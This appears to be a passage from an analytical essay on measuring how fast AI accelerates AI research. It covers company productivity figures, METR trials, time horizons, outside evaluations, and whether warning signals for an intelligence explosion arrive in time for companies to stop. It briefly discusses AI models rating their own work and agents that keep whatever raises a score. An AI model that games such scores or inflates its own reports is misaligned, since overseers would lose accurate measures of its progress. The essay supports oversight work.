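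These figures are compatible. The 52-fold result comes from a task with an exact goal, and faster code removes only one of the delays in research. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of this work, gives a reason to expect a gap when it reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still far behind them at choosing goals. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had also become a bottleneck.

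OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the heaviest tenth more than $7,000.

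eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 days measure how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers those agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a false start still adds a full day to the total.

Some of OpenAI's other data are more informative. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had grown too. One internal channel where researchers ask colleagues for technical help had become quieter, apparently because agents were answering the questions. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what agents produced. On tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed at least one human intervention.

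OpenAI thinks agents are "meaningfully accelerating research progress" but doesn't estimate a multiplier in its post. It also warns that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures.

### Is the research horizon flat?

OpenAI also published a chart of how often agents succeed at real tasks from its researchers, sorted by how long each would take a person. The company says success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. The writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reads the same chart as showing that the agents' 80% time horizon hardly changed from about 15 minutes.

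Both readings can be right. If success on six-hour tasks rose from 30% to 50%, agents would have become much more useful for long jobs. But if they still failed at one 15-minute task in five, the 80% horizon would still be 15 minutes.

The mix of tasks may also have changed. Researchers tend to give an agent harder work once it can do the easy work, so tasks that take a person an hour could be quite different in January and July. The line could then stay flat despite some real improvement. Even so, 15 minutes is far below the 80% horizon of a little over an hour that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. The comparison involves different models, but it fits METR's finding that agents do worse on messy work than on tasks with automatic scoring.

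### Tests by people outside the companies

Kirgis and colleagues tested a larger part of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

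Two cases can't establish a success rate, and authors may be unusually hard on a rival answer to their own question. But they know best which shortcuts would make a result worthless. The test has the same advantage as First Proof, which used unpublished mathematics. It is also more demanding, because the agents had to decide what evidence would answer the question.

AI does much better on research problems that come with a score. In an experiment at Anthropic, agents recovered 97% of a performance gap, while two human researchers recovered 23%, according to The Next Web. The agents could try many ideas and keep whatever raised the score, which wasn't possible in the test by Kirgis and colleagues because it had no score.

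Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loops are not yet self-sustaining, meaning that AI's help with research is not enough to keep the process accelerating by itself. This is what Yudkowsky calls an intelligence fizzle, and it is compatible with a multiplier well above 1. A company could do research twice as fast as it would without AI and still find that each gain leads to a smaller one.

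### Nobody sees the research that happens without AI

The progress multiplier divides actual progress by the progress that would have happened without AI. Anthropic can observe its progress in 2026 with Claude, but not what it would have achieved that year without Claude. If models started improving twice as fast, the cause might be AI, a new data centre or one good human idea.

Researchers asked how much AI helps them may badly misjudge it, as software developers did in a 2025 trial by METR. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but tasks took them 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

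A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took 119 minutes with it, while the developer thought it had taken 80. AI multiplied the developer's speed by 0.84, but the developer thought it had multiplied it by 1.25.

The slowdown is out of date, since the trial used tools from early 2025. The developers also knew their projects so well that there was less for AI to add. But they used the tools every day and still misjudged even whether the tools sped them up or slowed them down, and that finding probably carries over.

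METR ran a follow-up later in 2025. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the tasks AI helped with most were likely to be missing from the data.

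This problem will get worse as AI improves. As the tools become more useful, fewer people will agree to work without them, and those people and their tasks will be less typical. A company could solve this by ordering some of its teams to stop using AI for a few months, but it could fall behind its competitors by doing so.

Surveys at AI companies therefore deserve some scepticism. METR thought the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) repeats the concern about accuracy. That review covers Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so it doesn't apply to the more capable Mythos Preview.

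Even an accurate productivity figure wouldn't be a progress multiplier, because researchers also wait for computing power. Lifland and Jurkovic guessed that making researchers 50% more productive might speed up algorithmic progress by only 15%. If the same relationship held for larger gains, researchers who were four times as productive would speed up algorithmic progress about 1.6 times, and they would have to be more than seven times as productive to double it. Anthropic's staff could therefore be right about the fourfold gain while the company still finds no doubling in the pace of progress. But the 15% was a guess about much weaker AI, and the staff could also be overestimating their gain.

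### Companies and models that rate their own work

A mathematician can check a proof without asking the company whose AI produced it, but an outsider would need internal records to check a claim about research speed. Companies also have reasons to overstate their speed, to impress investors and recruits, or to understate it, to stay below a threshold that might oblige them to stop.

Anthropic says that benchmarks reveal a lot about what AI systems can do, but can't show how much those systems are speeding up AI development. The company has therefore promised to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside it, with access to systems and data comparable to what its own employees get (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). OpenAI says that the law should require companies to track publicly how close they are to recursive self-improvement.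 Outside evaluators could find out whether a company had left out unflattering figures, but they would know no better than the company what would have happened without AI.

Another weakness is that the companies use AI to produce the ratings. For its index, Anthropic has its own models estimate how much of each piece of work AI did, based on internal documents, including Slack messages. A model might give too much credit to an agent that wrote a neat summary, and too little to the person who had the idea in an unrecorded conversation. The index could also move when Anthropic changes the rating model, even if the work stays the same.

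OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded, and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Suppose agents clearly succeed at 50 tasks and clearly fail at 20, while the results of another 30 are unclear. Excluding the unclear results gives a success rate of 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%. Research whose value takes months to emerge is especially likely to have unclear results, so the published rate may mostly reflect the work that is easiest to judge.

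OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary. It says that the easiest figures to collect, such as the amount of code, are hard to interpret, and that figures closer to research progress are hard to validate.

### Is the signal too late?

Forecasters can wait for the evidence. If researchers establish in 2029 that the pace of AI progress doubled in 2028, forecasters can still score everyone's predictions. A company that is supposed to stop at the threshold has less time, because a sustained speed-up is only visible after it has lasted for a while.

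If a company needs six months of data to confirm that progress has doubled, it will have made a year's progress at the old pace by the time it is sure. If progress is five times as fast and confirmation takes three months, it will have made 15 months' progress. The delay is most dangerous if the pace is still rising. In the AI 2027 forecast, the median dates for the superhuman AI researcher and the superintelligent one are July and November 2027. A rule that requires several months of faster progress could take that whole interval to trigger.

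The delay matters much less if AI progress accelerates slowly. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that AI would go from replacing a company's coders to superintelligence within a year, and a 60% chance that it would do so in less than three. If it took several years, a company that learned of a doubling six months late would still have time to react.

Mathematics benchmarks have the opposite problem. Anyone who had chosen a near-perfect score on FrontierMath's Tier 4 as the warning sign would have raised the alarm in September 2026. That alarm would certainly have been early, and it may also have been false, because AI can solve very hard mathematics problems without being able to choose a good experiment. Even if an intelligence explosion followed a few years later, we would need some evidence that it and the score had a common cause before we could say that the score had predicted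 it.

The best warning would probably come from skills that are closer to research than theorem proving is, and that people can test before overall progress speeds up. Kokotajlo would like a careful study every six months of how much AI helps programmers, so that forecasters could extend the trend. Such studies would have to overcome METR's difficulty in finding people to work without AI, and they would still measure only coding.

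Research taste is harder to test, but Kokotajlo and Lifland mention two exercises that companies might use to train it. An AI could predict the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. Or developers could train it only on data from before a set date and ask it to name the most promising breakthroughs of the following six months. Either exercise could also serve as a test, and human researchers could take the first one under the same conditions. If the AI did much better than they did, that would be an early sign of faster research, as long as the experiments weren't all of a familiar kind.

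Companies could also track how often people have to step in. OpenAI would know before its next generation of models appeared if the share of successful long tasks that need an intervention had fallen from over half to almost zero. Anthropic would know just as early if some of its work had reached AL5. A large speed-up in research is hard to imagine without these changes, though neither would prove that research was faster.

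A timely signal also has to lead to action that slows the research. In August 2026 OpenAI had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted it to more secure research environments. In the following week, Astra-class models received 59.2% less computing power in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed. Its researchers moved computing power to other models, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Limits on one dangerous model may therefore do little to slow a company's research as a whole.
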